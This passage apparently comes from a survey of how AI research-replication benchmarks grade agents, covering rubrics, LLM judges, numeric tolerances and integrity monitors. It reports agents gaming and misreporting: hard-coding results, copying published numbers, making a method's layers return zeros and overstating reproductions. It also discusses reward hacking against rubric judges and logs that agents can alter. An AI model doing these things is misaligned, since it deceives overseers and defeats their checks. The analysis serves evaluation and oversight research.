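| Type of leaf | Requirement | Leaves | Files the judge sees |
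|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The source code appears to implement something correctly | 3,674 (44%) | Documentation, source code, `reproduce.sh` |
| Execution | A particular step ran successfully | 4,076 (49%) | The same files and the log of the run |
| Result match | The output agrees with a result in the paper | 566 (7%) | Documentation, `reproduce.sh`, the log and the output files |

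Every submission needs a script called `reproduce.sh` that runs all its experiments. A submission without it fails every execution and result leaf. Before grading, the researchers copy the submission to a new virtual machine with one GPU and run the script for up to 12 hours. The agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that most attempted very little of the original work.

The new run also prevents agents from getting credit for result files they wrote by hand, since the judge considers only output files that the run created or changed. But a program could write made-up numbers to a file during the run. The judge doesn't see the source code when it grades a result leaf, so it might accept those numbers, although the code leaves should still fail.

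### Calculating the score

A leaf scores 1 if the submission meets it and 0 otherwise. If a branch *v* has children *c₁* to *cₖ* with weights *w₁* to *wₖ*, its score is

S(*v*) = (Σ *wᵢ* S(*cᵢ*)) / (Σ *wᵢ*)

The calculation starts at the leaves and works up to the root, whose score is the submission's final score. The researchers set each weight by hand to reflect how important a requirement is compared with its siblings, regardless of how hard it is to meet.

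Take an invented rubric with two branches, the method (weight 3) and the main experiment (weight 2):

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Correct loss function | Code development | 2 | Pass |
| Method | Correct network | Code development | 1 | Fail |
| Main experiment | Correct training script | Code development | 1 | Pass |
| Main experiment | Training finished | Execution | 1 | Fail |
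| Main experiment | The method beats the baseline | Result match | 2 | Fail |

Method = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 2/3

Main experiment = (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 1/4

Final score = (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/4) / 5 = 50%

This agent gets half the marks without completing any training. With a correct network it would get 70%, still without producing a result. The loss function accounts for 40% of the total (3/5 × 2/3), twice as much as the paper's finding (2/5 × 2/4).

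### Credit without results

An agent running on OpenAI's o1 with the IterativeAgent scaffold scored 24.4% on PaperBench, averaging 43.3% on code leaves, 4.5% on execution leaves and 0.0% on result leaves. A score of 24% therefore doesn't mean that an agent replicated a quarter of a paper's findings. Human experts also got most of their credit for code. Their best attempts at three papers averaged 72.4% on code, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on results.

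Starace and colleagues acknowledge that result leaves alone would be enough in principle, because replication means matching the results. They chose this system because nearly all the agents of 2025 would otherwise have scored close to zero, and the benchmark would not have measured their progress in writing code. This is a good reason for partial credit, but readers need the scores for each type of leaf as well as the total.

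The rubrics also don't record exactly which criteria depend on which others, so an agent can get credit for evaluation code even if the model that code is supposed to evaluate doesn't exist. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could include these dependencies.

A stricter alternative is to require submissions to meet every criterion. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, using directions and success conditions that scientists had set. A submission passes only if it meets every condition for integrity, completeness and scientific success. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents passed, and 114 failed on integrity. Under this rule, good code can't make up for a missing or invented result. But a single grading error can fail a sound submission, as it can under EXP-Bench's strict scoring.

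### Grading code without running it

Starace and colleagues estimated that in a full PaperBench evaluation, a 12-hour attempt at one paper with o1 costs $400 in model fees, plus $66 for grading. They therefore offer a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the rubric items that assess code and never runs the submission. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

Code-Dev cannot show whether a program starts, finishes training or produces the paper's result. A judge may also overlook a small error in a formula that would be obvious from the output. For o1, the correlation between Code-Dev scores and full scores was 0.48. Starace and colleagues call Code-Dev a "preliminary noisy indication" of full performance.

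Researchers still use it because it costs less. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a tool that supplies agents with working code for techniques from related papers. Its developers tested it on five Code-Dev papers and counted the best of three attempts at each. The tool raised one agent's average from 42.3% to 53.2%, which the abstract presents as a gain on PaperBench. The increase shows only that the agent's code met more of the criteria, since nobody checked whether the agent reproduced more of the papers' results.

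### How well the judge agrees with people

PaperBench's judge, which runs on o3-mini, grades one leaf at a time. It receives the paper, the authors' clarifications, the criterion and the relevant files. If the submission is too long, the judge ranks the files and then reads at most ten.

To test it, Starace and colleagues collected partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and others adapted from the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the researchers compared the judge's grades with theirs. They measured agreement with F1, which combines two quantities:

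- Precision (P) is the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed.
- Recall (R) is the share of the human graders' passes that the judge also passed.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose human graders pass 40 of 100 leaves, and the judge passes 42, including 34 of those 40. The judge's precision is 34/42 = 0.81, its recall is 34/40 = 0.85, and its F1 is 0.83.

That is also the average F1 across papers that Starace and colleagues report for their judge. Random grading scored 0.49. An o1 judge reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. With o3-mini, agreement was highest on result leaves (0.94), followed by execution leaves (0.82) and code leaves (0.72). Code-Dev uses only code leaves, which the o3-mini judge graded least accurately.

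*ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests agents that write research reports, measured agreement between LLM judges and people and reports F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76 on pass-or-fail criteria. Agreement was about 20 percentage points lower when the grading included a middle grade for partial success, which supports PaperBench's choice to grade the leaves of its rubrics as pass or fail.

The final scores remain quite uncertain even with an F1 of 0.83. In the example above, the judge makes 14 mistakes, but they almost cancel out, so it passes 42% of the leaves instead of 40%. If people had passed 34 leaves and the judge had passed those and 14 others, F1 would still be 0.83, but the judge would pass 48% instead of 34%. Precision and recall were both 0.83 in the actual test, which suggests the errors were fairly balanced on average. They may not be balanced for every agent, and errors on heavily weighted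 leaves affect the score more.

The test also covered only five papers, and its submissions may not resemble what agents write. None of the submissions was designed to fool the judge, though Starace and colleagues recommend testing this in the future. Because they treated the human grades as correct, F1 doesn't show how often two experts would disagree about the same leaf.

### Rubrics written by a language model

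In 2025, Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 could summarise papers well but could not write a reliable rubric on their own. A year later, Falck and colleagues left this job to Claude Opus 4.7 for the figure-replication tasks in Replica. Each rubric covers five areas:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
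- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it followed the rules and avoided cheating

The judge, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5, has ten minutes to inspect the tested agent's files and the record of its work, and it can rerun the code. It gives each area a score between 0 and 1, and the final score is their average. An agent that gets a zero only for integrity can still score up to 0.8, though a faked experiment should lose marks in other areas too.

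Falck and colleagues compared this judge with a simpler one that used the same general instructions for every task. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, two rankings with a tau of τ put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs in the same order.

| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself | 0.66 | 83% |
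| Simpler judge with itself | 0.46 | 73% |
| One person with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with people | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge with people | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubric made the judge much more consistent. Averaging three of its scores reduced random variation as much as averaging eight from the simpler judge. But a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not significantly more than half (p = 0.109).

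These human rankings come from the disputed tasks described earlier. The rubric judge seems more reliable for large score differences than for small ones. When it scored the team's own agent, Faraday, at least 0.2 points above two other agents, people also ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 cases.

### Checkpoints for each stage

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) separately grades each stage of a replication, which here means testing a claim on new data. Human teams had already attempted to replicate all 39 of its cases, which come from the social and behavioural sciences. The teams' results met the agreed criteria for success in 20 cases and fell short in 19, so an agent can't do well by assuming that every paper is right.

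| Stage | Task | Checkpoints | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Collect information about the claim | 936 | 0 to 3 each |
| Extraction | Find new data online | 86 | Match with the human team's sources |
| Generation | Plan the replication | 1,170 | 0 or 3 each |
| Generation | Set up and run the analysis | 390 | 0 or 1 each |
| Interpretation | Explain the results | 507 | 0 to 3 each |
| Interpretation | Decide whether the criteria were met | 39 | Correct or incorrect |

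An LLM judge grades most of these 3,128 checkpoints, usually by comparing the agent's work with the human team's documents. It grades the run itself by inspecting the logs, without a reference answer. Nguyen and colleagues convert the scores to a scale of 0 to 100 and report them separately, so that a high score for code can't offset a wrong verdict.

High scores for the intermediate stages often came with wrong verdicts. An agent running on o3 scored 95 for both execution and interpretation, but only 26 of its 39 verdicts were correct. An agent running on GPT-5-mini scored 87 for interpretation but got only 19 verdicts right, one fewer than it would have by always answering "criteria met".

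The scores also depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, the o3 agent led on interpretation with 94.5, ahead of the GPT-5 agent with 91.3. With GPT-5 as the judge, the o3 agent fell to third with 72.1, and the GPT-5 agent led with 77.4. On 128 checkpoints that people had also graded, GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.66 and GPT-5's at 0.53. The two models' scores correlated with each other at only 0.40. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4o for their main results, but because the ranking changes with the judge, it is weak evidence of which agent interprets results better.

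### Using a rubric for training

A rubric can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday this way. They averaged three of the judge's scores for each attempt and had the judge estimate how much each of the agent's steps contributed. When they removed these estimates late in training, the agent's performance collapsed after about 50 training steps.

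Grading errors matter more in training than in a test. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

Averaging several scores reduces the noise but not the bias. If a judge favors long answers, for instance, a test will overrate agents that write them. An agent trained against the same judge will learn to write longer answers whether or not they are better, which researchers call reward hacking.

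Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking on written answers to medical and science questions. They trained models against a single judge and checked its decisions with a panel of three stronger models. Before training, the weaker of their two main judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, which is about as accurate as PaperBench's judge was when compared with people. Among criteria that the judge newly began to credit during training, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

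The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. They passed criteria with several parts when the answer met only some of them, gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, and accepted content that was only on a related topic. Judges could make similar errors on PaperBench's code leaves, for example by passing a function because it has the right name and most of the right steps.

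A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises another result from the same experiments. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Criteria that required the answer to include something carried about 90% of the rubric's weight. The trained model included more, but its answers became less concise and less accurate. Many of PaperBench's criteria similarly require some code or output to be present, so training on them could reward large, messy submissions.

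Falck and colleagues hope their approach makes reward hacking less likely, because the judge examines the whole attempt afterwards and the agent never sees the rubric. Their judge can also run code, which should make a false result harder to pass off as real. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't show their models the rubric during training either, and the models still learned to exploit the weaker judge.

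*Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects the problem by regularly grading the agent with a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise faster than the stronger judge's, the agent is probably learning to raise its score without doing better work. The paper proposes leaving out some of the criteria at each training step. Falck and colleagues used the same type of judge both to train Faraday and to compare it with other agents, so their human rankings are the main independent evidence that Faraday improved.

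## Grading by comparing numbers

When an experiment produces a number, graders can compare the agent's result with a reference, which usually takes less judgment than applying a rubric. They have to choose the reference and a tolerance, which is how far the agent's result may differ from it. AutoExperiment, CORE-Bench and RECLAIM make these choices differently.

### Three matching rules

In AutoExperiment, Kim and colleagues run the original code with the same command that the agent receives, and use its output as the reference. If *xⱼ* is the agent's result in experiment *j* and *rⱼ* is the reference, the agent passes when

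|*xⱼ* − *rⱼ*| / |*rⱼ*| ≤ 0.05 for every *j*

A single result outside the 5% band fails the whole task. Nobody inspects the code, so an incorrect function passes if it changes every result by less than 5%.

For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which one further run should fall 95% of the time. The standard formula for *n* runs with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s* is

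*x̄* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *t* comes from a statistical table and depends on *n*. For three runs it is 4.30, so the interval is *x̄* ± 4.97*s*. If the runs gave accuracies of 79.0%, 79.4% and 79.8%, the agent could report anything from 77.4% to 81.4%. The tolerance adapts to how much the experiment varies, although three runs give only a rough estimate of that.

Only 17 of CORE-Bench's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the others, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value, so an agent that reported 0.8333 could fail because the answer key contained 0.83. In the corrected version, Nadgir and colleagues accept unrounded answers in such cases and allow a tiny margin at both ends of every interval.

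RECLAIM uses the number printed in the paper. The rule depends on the kind of target:

| Kind of target | Papers | The agent's result must |
|---|---|---|
| Specific value | 62 | Lie within the authors' stated tolerance, or within 5% if they state none |
| Direction | 21 | Beat the baseline by any margin |
| Threshold | 14 | Reach the stated value |
| Size of a difference | 1 | Show a difference close to the one claimed |
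| Range | 1 | Fall inside the range |

Salunkhe and colleagues forbid the 5% rule for comparisons with a baseline, because a method can come within 5% of a baseline and still do worse. Under their rule, a method that scores 41% against a baseline's 40% succeeds. This is logical but ignores chance, since a method no better than its baseline would win about half of such comparisons if both results vary between runs.

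An LLM judge then converts the comparison and the quality of the run into a score:

| Score | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Target met, with random seeds fixed or several runs averaged | Reproduced |
| 9 | Target met in a single run of an experiment that varies | Reproduced |
| 8 | Target met, with minor deviations | Reproduced |
| 7 | Result just outside the target, or inside it with an unresolved deviation | Partial |
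| 6 | Right quantity measured, but a clear miss | Partial |
| 2 to 5 | Weaker attempts, from a failed start to an honest reconstruction with a different result | Not reproduced |
| 1 | No evidence that the experiment ran | Unverifiable |
| 0 | Faked or misreported result | Disqualified |

The scale preserves information that a pass or fail grade would lose, but the rubric sets no numerical boundary between "just outside" and a clear miss. The rubric also contradicts itself by stating that random variation never affects the score, while making the difference between 9 and 10 depend on how the agent handled such variation. Both scores count as reproduced, so this does not change any verdict.

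### How strict 5% is

A relative tolerance of 5% can be lenient or strict depending on the size of the reference number. The table applies it to SharpZO's accuracy on satellite images and the error rate of the yesno speech recogniser, both from earlier sections, and shows each result in two equivalent forms. (EXP-Bench itself sets a threshold of 1% for the yesno task.)

| Result | Reference | Accepted range |
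|---|---|---|
| SharpZO, accuracy | 79.42% | 75.45% to 83.39% |
| SharpZO, error rate | 20.58% | 19.55% to 21.61% |
| yesno, word error rate | 0.42% | 0.40% to 0.44% |
| yesno, word accuracy | 99.58% | 94.60% or more |

For SharpZO, an agent passes if its model reaches 75.5% accuracy, even though that model makes 19% more mistakes than the original. The same agent would have failed if the paper had reported error rate instead of accuracy.

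The yesno test contains 240 words, so the error rate can only be 0%, 0.42%, 0.83% and so on. Only a system with exactly one error scores within 5% of the reference, so even a system with no errors fails. If the same rule were applied to word accuracy, it would accept up to 12 errors.

A correct system could easily fail the stricter version by chance. Suppose an agent rebuilds the recogniser perfectly and it has a 1 in 240 chance of getting each word wrong, independently of the others. It makes one error on average, but the probability of exactly one is

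(239/240)²³⁹ ≈ 0.37

It would therefore fail 63% of the time even with correct code. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and the test recordings stay the same from run to run.

A relative tolerance also doesn't work near zero. One of RECLAIM's targets is a distance of "~0 cm after convergence", and 5% of zero is zero. Taken literally, the rule would reject a result of 0.01 mm, so the judge has to decide what is close enough.

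### Random variation between runs

Neural network training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so results vary between runs. Fixing the random seed removes much of this variation, but different chips and software versions can still round numbers differently, and small differences can grow over a long training run. Results can also vary when a language model's output is sampled at random.

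Salunkhe and colleagues took some targets from papers that report how much their results vary, and the 5% rule can allow far more or far less than that variation. For an accuracy of 94.57 ± 0.33%, it allows 4.73 points either way, 14 times the reported variation. For a score of 138.0 ± 88.1, from one of the 14 extra papers used only to develop the benchmark, it allows 6.9. If 88.1 is the standard deviation between runs and the results follow a bell curve, a correct run would match only about 6% of the time. The rubric accepts an explicit margin from the authors in place of 5%, but it doesn't specify whether a figure after "±" counts as one.

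A correct program is more likely to fail by chance when several results must match. AutoExperiment tasks average about 6 experiments with one function missing and about 12 with five. If a correct program had an independent 98% chance of landing within 5% of the expected result on each experiment, it would pass 89% of tasks with 6 experiments (0.98⁶) and 78% of tasks with 12 (0.98¹²). Chance could therefore explain part of the fall in scores as more functions are removed, but the fall is far too steep for chance to explain most of it. The pass rate of the agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 36.5% with one function missing to 9.6% with two.

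CORE-Bench handles variation best of the three, partly because its builders chose experiments that had stable results and were short enough to run three times each. Even so, a 95% interval should reject about one correct answer in 20 on the questions whose answers vary.

### The paper's number or the code's number

The published number often differs from the output of the released code. Suppose a paper reports 80% and its code now gives 72%. AutoExperiment's rule compares the agent's result with the code's output, so an agent that runs the code faithfully and gets 72% matches, while one that builds the method from the text and gets 80% fails. RECLAIM's rule compares the result with the published number, so only the second agent matches.

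Grading against the code's output tests whether the agent can run or restore a program. CORE-Bench has this aim, so Siegel and colleagues don't check the numbers in the paper. Grading against the published number tests whether someone can still obtain the claimed result, which matters more to science, but the score then depends on the paper's accuracy as well as the agent's ability.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, covering 72 papers. They found them in complaints on GitHub and in reports by people who had tried to reproduce published work. They distinguish three types:

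- In a difference, the code does something other than what the paper describes. These make up 55% of the total.
- In a paper omission, the code contains an important component that the paper doesn't mention.
- In a code omission, the paper describes a step that is missing from the code.

In one example, the paper describes a layer that scales and shifts its input by two calculated amounts, but the code first squeezes both amounts into the range from 0 to 1, which limits what the layer can do. About a quarter of the discrepancies concern the algorithm, and another quarter concern the loss function. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that discrepancies arise when different people write the paper and the code, when authors simplify a description for readability, or when they change the code without updating the text.

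The collection cannot show how common the problem is, because it contains only discrepancies that somebody noticed and reported. Some of the repositories are reimplementations by people who didn't write the paper. Still, 50 of the 92 discrepancies came from a pool of 171 reproduction reports, so close readers seem to find them fairly often. The definition covers discrepancies in the method, not ordinary bugs, so some may barely change the final number.

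Like the missing details discussed earlier, such a mismatch can cause an agent that follows the paper to fail if the grader compares its output with the original code's. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing papers whose text closely matches the code and confirming that the code reproduces all the published results. The two reference points should therefore rarely differ in AutoExperiment, but a benchmark built from ordinary papers would need a similar check.

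Language models aren't yet reliable enough for that check. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 models, and the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. Newer models may do better.

The code's output can also change after publication. In one RECLAIM run, two incompatible package versions silently broke a program for converting the authors' dataset, and the agent trained on the faulty data before it noticed. A fresh reference run on the same computer would have had the same fault, so an agent that never noticed the fault could have matched the reference result. Also comparing the reference run with the paper would have exposed the problem.

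### Shortened training runs

Taking the reference from a fresh run lets graders change the experiment. AutoExperiment limits each attempt to 30 minutes, which is too short for some of the original training runs, so Kim and colleagues shorten some experiments, for instance by reducing the number of training steps. The published numbers no longer apply to the shortened experiments, but running the original code under the same conditions gives a new reference.

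A short training run may not distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Some mistakes have little effect until late in training. Early results may also vary more, which could make correct code fail the comparison.

To check this, Kim and colleagues took 92 attempts by a GPT-4o agent, each with one function missing, and compared the verdicts of the short and full experiments. Precision was 0.959, meaning that almost all attempts that passed the short test also passed the full one. Recall was 0.949, so the short test failed few attempts that passed the full one. With weighting, precision was the same and recall was 0.922.

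The weighted figures are consistent with 49 attempts passing the short test, 51 passing the full one and 47 passing both. The two tests would then disagree on 6 of the 92 attempts, with the short test wrongly passing two and wrongly failing four. This is a small amount of error to accept for a benchmark that would otherwise be too slow to run. However, the check covers only one model in the easiest setting, and tasks with more missing functions involve more experiments, so the two tests could disagree in more places.

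### RECLAIM's 76 near misses

In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 runs, the agent carried out a faithful version of the experiment but its result missed the target. This was the most common outcome, slightly more frequent than successful reproduction. A language model classified each run after reading its record.

| Tier | Faithful runs that missed | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run (code and weights released) | 24 | 136 | 18% |
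| Retrain (no weights) | 37 | 132 | 28% |
| Reimplement (no code) | 15 | 132 | 11% |

The two strongest agents, running on Muse Spark 1.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, account for 53 of the 76 near misses. Weaker agents more often failed before producing a valid number to compare, so a near miss is partly a sign of competence.

Without a human reproduction, Salunkhe and colleagues cannot separate the agents' errors from errors in the papers or variation between runs and machines. Suppose a paper reports 80% and an agent gets 70%. If a careful person followed the same method on the same machines and repeatedly got about 80%, the agent probably made a mistake. If the person also got 70% every time, the fault would more likely lie in the paper or the computing environment. Results scattered between 68% and 82% would suggest that the difference was due to chance. The agents' own results don't show this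 spread, because each agent tried each paper only once.

The breakdown by tier is only weak evidence of what caused the misses. Near misses are most common where the agent has to train the model itself, which is consistent with random variation, but training also gives the agent more settings to get wrong. Chance is less likely to explain many of the 24 misses in the Run tier, since results usually vary less when evaluating a finished model than when training one. If several agents missed the same target, that would suggest a problem with the paper, but they might also have misread it in the same way.

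The uncertainty is large enough to affect RECLAIM's overall result. The judge confirmed 73 reproductions, or 18% of the runs. If all 76 near misses were due to chance, the machines or the papers, agents would have done the work correctly in 149 runs, or 37%. The true share is probably between 18% and 37%.

The main obstacles to finding out are the work involved and the difficulty of confirming with every paper's authors what they had intended. Salunkhe and colleagues decided against a human reproduction for these reasons. For the 33 papers without code, somebody would also have to write a correct implementation first. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The estimates for the 100 experiments add up to about 1,154 H100-hours, so running each three times would take roughly 3,460 H100-hours. At the $2 per hour that Salunkhe and colleagues use in their accounts, this would cost about $6,900,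 if the estimates are right.

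## Checking that results came from a real run

An agent can report the right number without having run the right experiment. In RECLAIM the agent knows the target from the start, and in EXP-Bench it can often guess the conclusion from the question. A grader who compared only final answers would accept a copied number, an invented one, or a real one from another experiment. Several benchmarks therefore also check how the agent obtained its result.

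PaperBench reruns the agent's finished code on a clean machine. EXP-Bench reruns some code, but only after a language model has searched the agent's log for forbidden actions. RECLAIM relies on records of the original run instead of rerunning any code: the commands, the programs' output and the files the agent left behind. Reading records takes far less compute than repeating a long training run, but it works only if the records are complete and genuine.

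### EXP-Bench's monitor

Kon and colleagues have their integrity monitor search each log for three kinds of violation:

- opening the research paper, for example as a PDF
- using Git to switch to another branch or an earlier version, which could bring back the hidden scripts
- using fake, hard-coded or placeholder data in place of results from an experiment

An agent that opens the paper or restores a script has seen the answer but may still have run a real experiment, whereas one that invents data leaves no experiment to grade. The monitor treats all of these as failures, and the researchers discard such runs before executing their code. The monitor also records a possible cause when the log contains evidence of one, such as a program crash or a model's refusal to do the task on ethical grounds.

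The published results don't include a clear count of runs that failed the monitor. For the o3-mini agent, at most 41 of 461 runs (9%) can have failed, because the researchers executed the other 420 and every run they executed had passed. For Nova Pro under the same scaffold, they executed only 56 runs, and it is unclear how many of the other 405 failed the monitor and how many they simply left out.

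The monitor doesn't check whether the agent ran the right experiment. An agent that trains the wrong model on real data passes, and the judge that grades the setup has to catch the mistake.

### RECLAIM's auditor

RECLAIM combines the integrity check with the grading. Salunkhe and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an auditor for every run, with instructions to treat the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims and to start from a score of zero. Its work follows roughly this order:

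1. Find the target number in the paper and establish which dataset, model and settings produced it.
2. Open the agent's report and every file it cites.
3. Find the command that produced the reported number, and look for signs that it ran, such as training logs, a plausible running time and new output files.
4. Try to refute the number, for example by searching the agent's code for the exact value or checking whether a results file is older than the run.
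5. Recalculate the number from saved outputs where this is quick.

For claims that a method beats a baseline, the auditor has to check the baseline's number as closely as the method's, because an agent could also make the method look better by copying or weakening the baseline.

Recalculation gives the strongest evidence. In one run, an agent tested Toto, a forecasting model, and reported an error of 0.6166, compared with 0.617 in the paper. The auditor applied the paper's scoring method to the agent's raw predictions and got the same value. The auditor can't repeat the experiment because each of its commands stops after 60 seconds and it has about 25 rounds of tool use per run.

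The auditor records each problem as a flag with one of three severities:

| Severity | Meaning | Effect on the score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A minor point, such as a disclosed repair to the authors' code | At most 8 |
| Medium | A deviation that weakens the evidence but doesn't invalidate it | At most 8, and only if the deviation didn't change the measured quantity |
| High | An invented or copied number, or one from a materially different experiment | 0 |

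A short program enforces the most important limits. If the auditor raises a high-severity flag but awards an 8, the program changes the score to 0. If the auditor awards 6 or more but reports no evidence of execution, the program lowers the score to 1.

The scaffold logs every command, but it stores the log in a folder that the agent can write to. Salunkhe and colleagues have no check that would detect a change, so they tell the auditor to distrust the logs. Keeping a second copy where the agent can't change it would be safer. The scaffold also deletes oversized files before the audit, so the outputs needed to recalculate a score may be gone. If the agent's predictions were saved, recalculating the score from them would not reveal whether the agent had invented them.

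### Agreement with human graders

Three people graded all 396 runs that started, using the same rubric and without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on whether the agent had reproduced the result matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

An F1 of 0.82 leaves room for a fair number of errors. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions. If the human graders had also confirmed 73, the two would have agreed on about 60, and each would have accepted about 13 runs that the other rejected. The overall success rate would be the same, but nearly one in five of the reproductions each confirmed would be in dispute.

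Only one person graded each run, so there is no measure of how often two people would disagree. The graders also worked from the same files as the auditor, and an altered log could have misled both. The figure covers only the verdict on reproduction, not how often people agreed that a run deserved a zero for a serious violation, which matters most for counting fabricated results.

Salunkhe and colleagues compare their figure with the 0.83 that Starace and colleagues report for PaperBench's judge. The two figures are close, but PaperBench's is for judging single criteria, many of which are easier to check than an entire run.

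### Hard-coded, copied and altered results

The problems these checks find fall into four broad groups:

| Problem | What the agent does | How a grader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded result | Types a value into its code or a results file | Search the code for the reported value |
| Copied number | Takes a value from the paper or from a file the authors released | Look for a computation behind the value; compare file dates with the time of the run |
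| Improper edit | Changes code, data or logs so that the result no longer measures the intended quantity | Compare the changed files with the originals |
| Overstated report | Presents a miss or a different experiment as a success | Compare the report with the outputs |

In the HEAL run described earlier, the agent hard-coded its results by typing accuracy scores into result files. Searching for a hard-coded value finds simple cases, but code that generates plausible random numbers contains no fixed value to find. In that case, the grader has to notice that nothing in the code calculates the result from data.

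Copying was the main failure in nine RECLAIM runs, including four by the agent on MiniMax-M2.7 and three by the agent on Muse Spark 1.2. Salunkhe and colleagues count a run as this failure only if the agent ran the right experiment, got a number that missed the target, found a better one in the original authors' repository and reported that instead. Other runs may have included copying as a lesser problem.

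The penalty for copying depends on whether the agent disclosed it, because its instructions encourage it to use files the authors have released. An agent that presents a copied number as its own measurement gets zero. If it says the number came from a released file, it can get up to 4 points, which still counts as not reproduced because a value calculated from the authors' saved results would be the same even if those results were wrong.

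Edits are harder to judge because agents often have to change the authors' code to make it work. In the released code for LayerNorm Scaling, a technique for training language models, a mismatch between capital and small letters kept the program from ever switching the technique on. The agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash noticed this, corrected two lines and disclosed the change. It then got a result close to the paper's, and the auditor gave it 8 points.

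The MiniMax agent tried to reproduce a paper on Neural Block Linearization, a method that replaces some of a language model's attention layers with simpler calculations so that it generates text faster. The agent's faithful version missed the published speed-up. It then changed the code so that these layers returned only zeros, which takes even less computing but removes the replacement calculation that the paper is about. The auditor gave the run zero points.

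Requiring agents to disclose every edit and show that they are still measuring the right quantity makes more sense than banning edits, which would have ruled out both changes. Changes to the evaluation code, test data or logs deserve the closest scrutiny because they can improve a result without changing the method.

### Reports that claim too much

An agent can also run real code and describe the outcome wrongly. One RECLAIM paper presents a way to train compressed neural networks, with a target accuracy of 79.01% on a set of small images. The paper has no released code. The Muse Spark agent wrote the paper's update rule as it understood it, but after two passes through the data the network reached only 11.80% accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten categories. A standard optimiser reached 83.26% in the same test.

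The agent continued with the standard optimiser, obtained 89.26% accuracy and reported that it had reproduced the paper. According to the auditor, it had in effect run the baseline that the paper argues against. The agent did obtain this accuracy, but with a different method from the paper's. The result was also too high to match the target, which was a specific value rather than a minimum.

A run by the agent on Qwen3.6-27B looks more like confusion. The task was to find short routes through 5,000 points with one option switched off. Because of a common programming error, the paper's script read the word "False" as true, so the option stayed on. The agent got identical results with both settings and correctly identified the cause. But one round later, it wrote that it was running the version without the option. It then reported its gap of 2.86% from the best routes as a reproduction of the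 paper's 3.25%, although 2.86% was the paper's figure with the option on. The auditor gave it 6 points, a partial result.

In another run, the MiniMax agent accurately reported that it had fallen short of the paper's result. Its first attempt crashed, but the command returned the exit code that normally means success, because the agent had linked the authors' script to a second command that saved the output. A grader therefore has to read a program's output as well as its exit code. The agent found the error in the output, fixed it and obtained an accuracy of 39%, against about 46% in the paper. It considered another run but decided against it, and reported 39% as a partial result.

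### What a log can show about intent

A log mostly records an agent's actions. It can show that the agent typed in a number after an experiment failed, or that it had read the correct method before replacing it, and whether it disclosed the replacement. This doesn't establish why the agent acted as it did, so words such as "fabricated", which suggest an attempt to deceive, can go beyond the evidence in the log.

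In the Neural Block Linearization run, the agent had read the authors' calculation long before bypassing it, so it had the information to see the difference. It disclosed in its final report that its edit skipped this calculation. The agent with the standard optimiser also named the optimiser in its report. But both gave a number from the wrong experiment in place of the paper's result. A zero in RECLAIM therefore means that the number is unusable as evidence, not that the agent was dishonest.

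Placeholders also make it hard to tell a mistake from deception. Programmers often insert a temporary value to test whether the rest of a program works, which is harmless if they label it and replace it before reporting results. An agent that forgets to replace it leaves the same false result as one that meant to mislead. The invented scores in the HEAL run could be forgotten placeholders or an attempt to mislead.

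Some models also write out their reasoning as they work, which can help, as it did with the route-finding run, but this text may omit or misstate what led to an action. The records for Muse Spark 1.2 contain even less, with only a one-line comment per round. For grading, it is more practical to ask whether the final report would mislead a reader. That question can be answered from the report and the evidence alone, and it also covers honest mistakes.

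### How often agents overstate their results

At the end of each RECLAIM run, the agent states whether it believes it reproduced the result. The scaffold could read this statement in 359 runs. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 are combined here because only their total number of claims can be calculated from the published totals.

| Agent's model | Reproductions claimed | Reproductions confirmed |
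|---|---|---|
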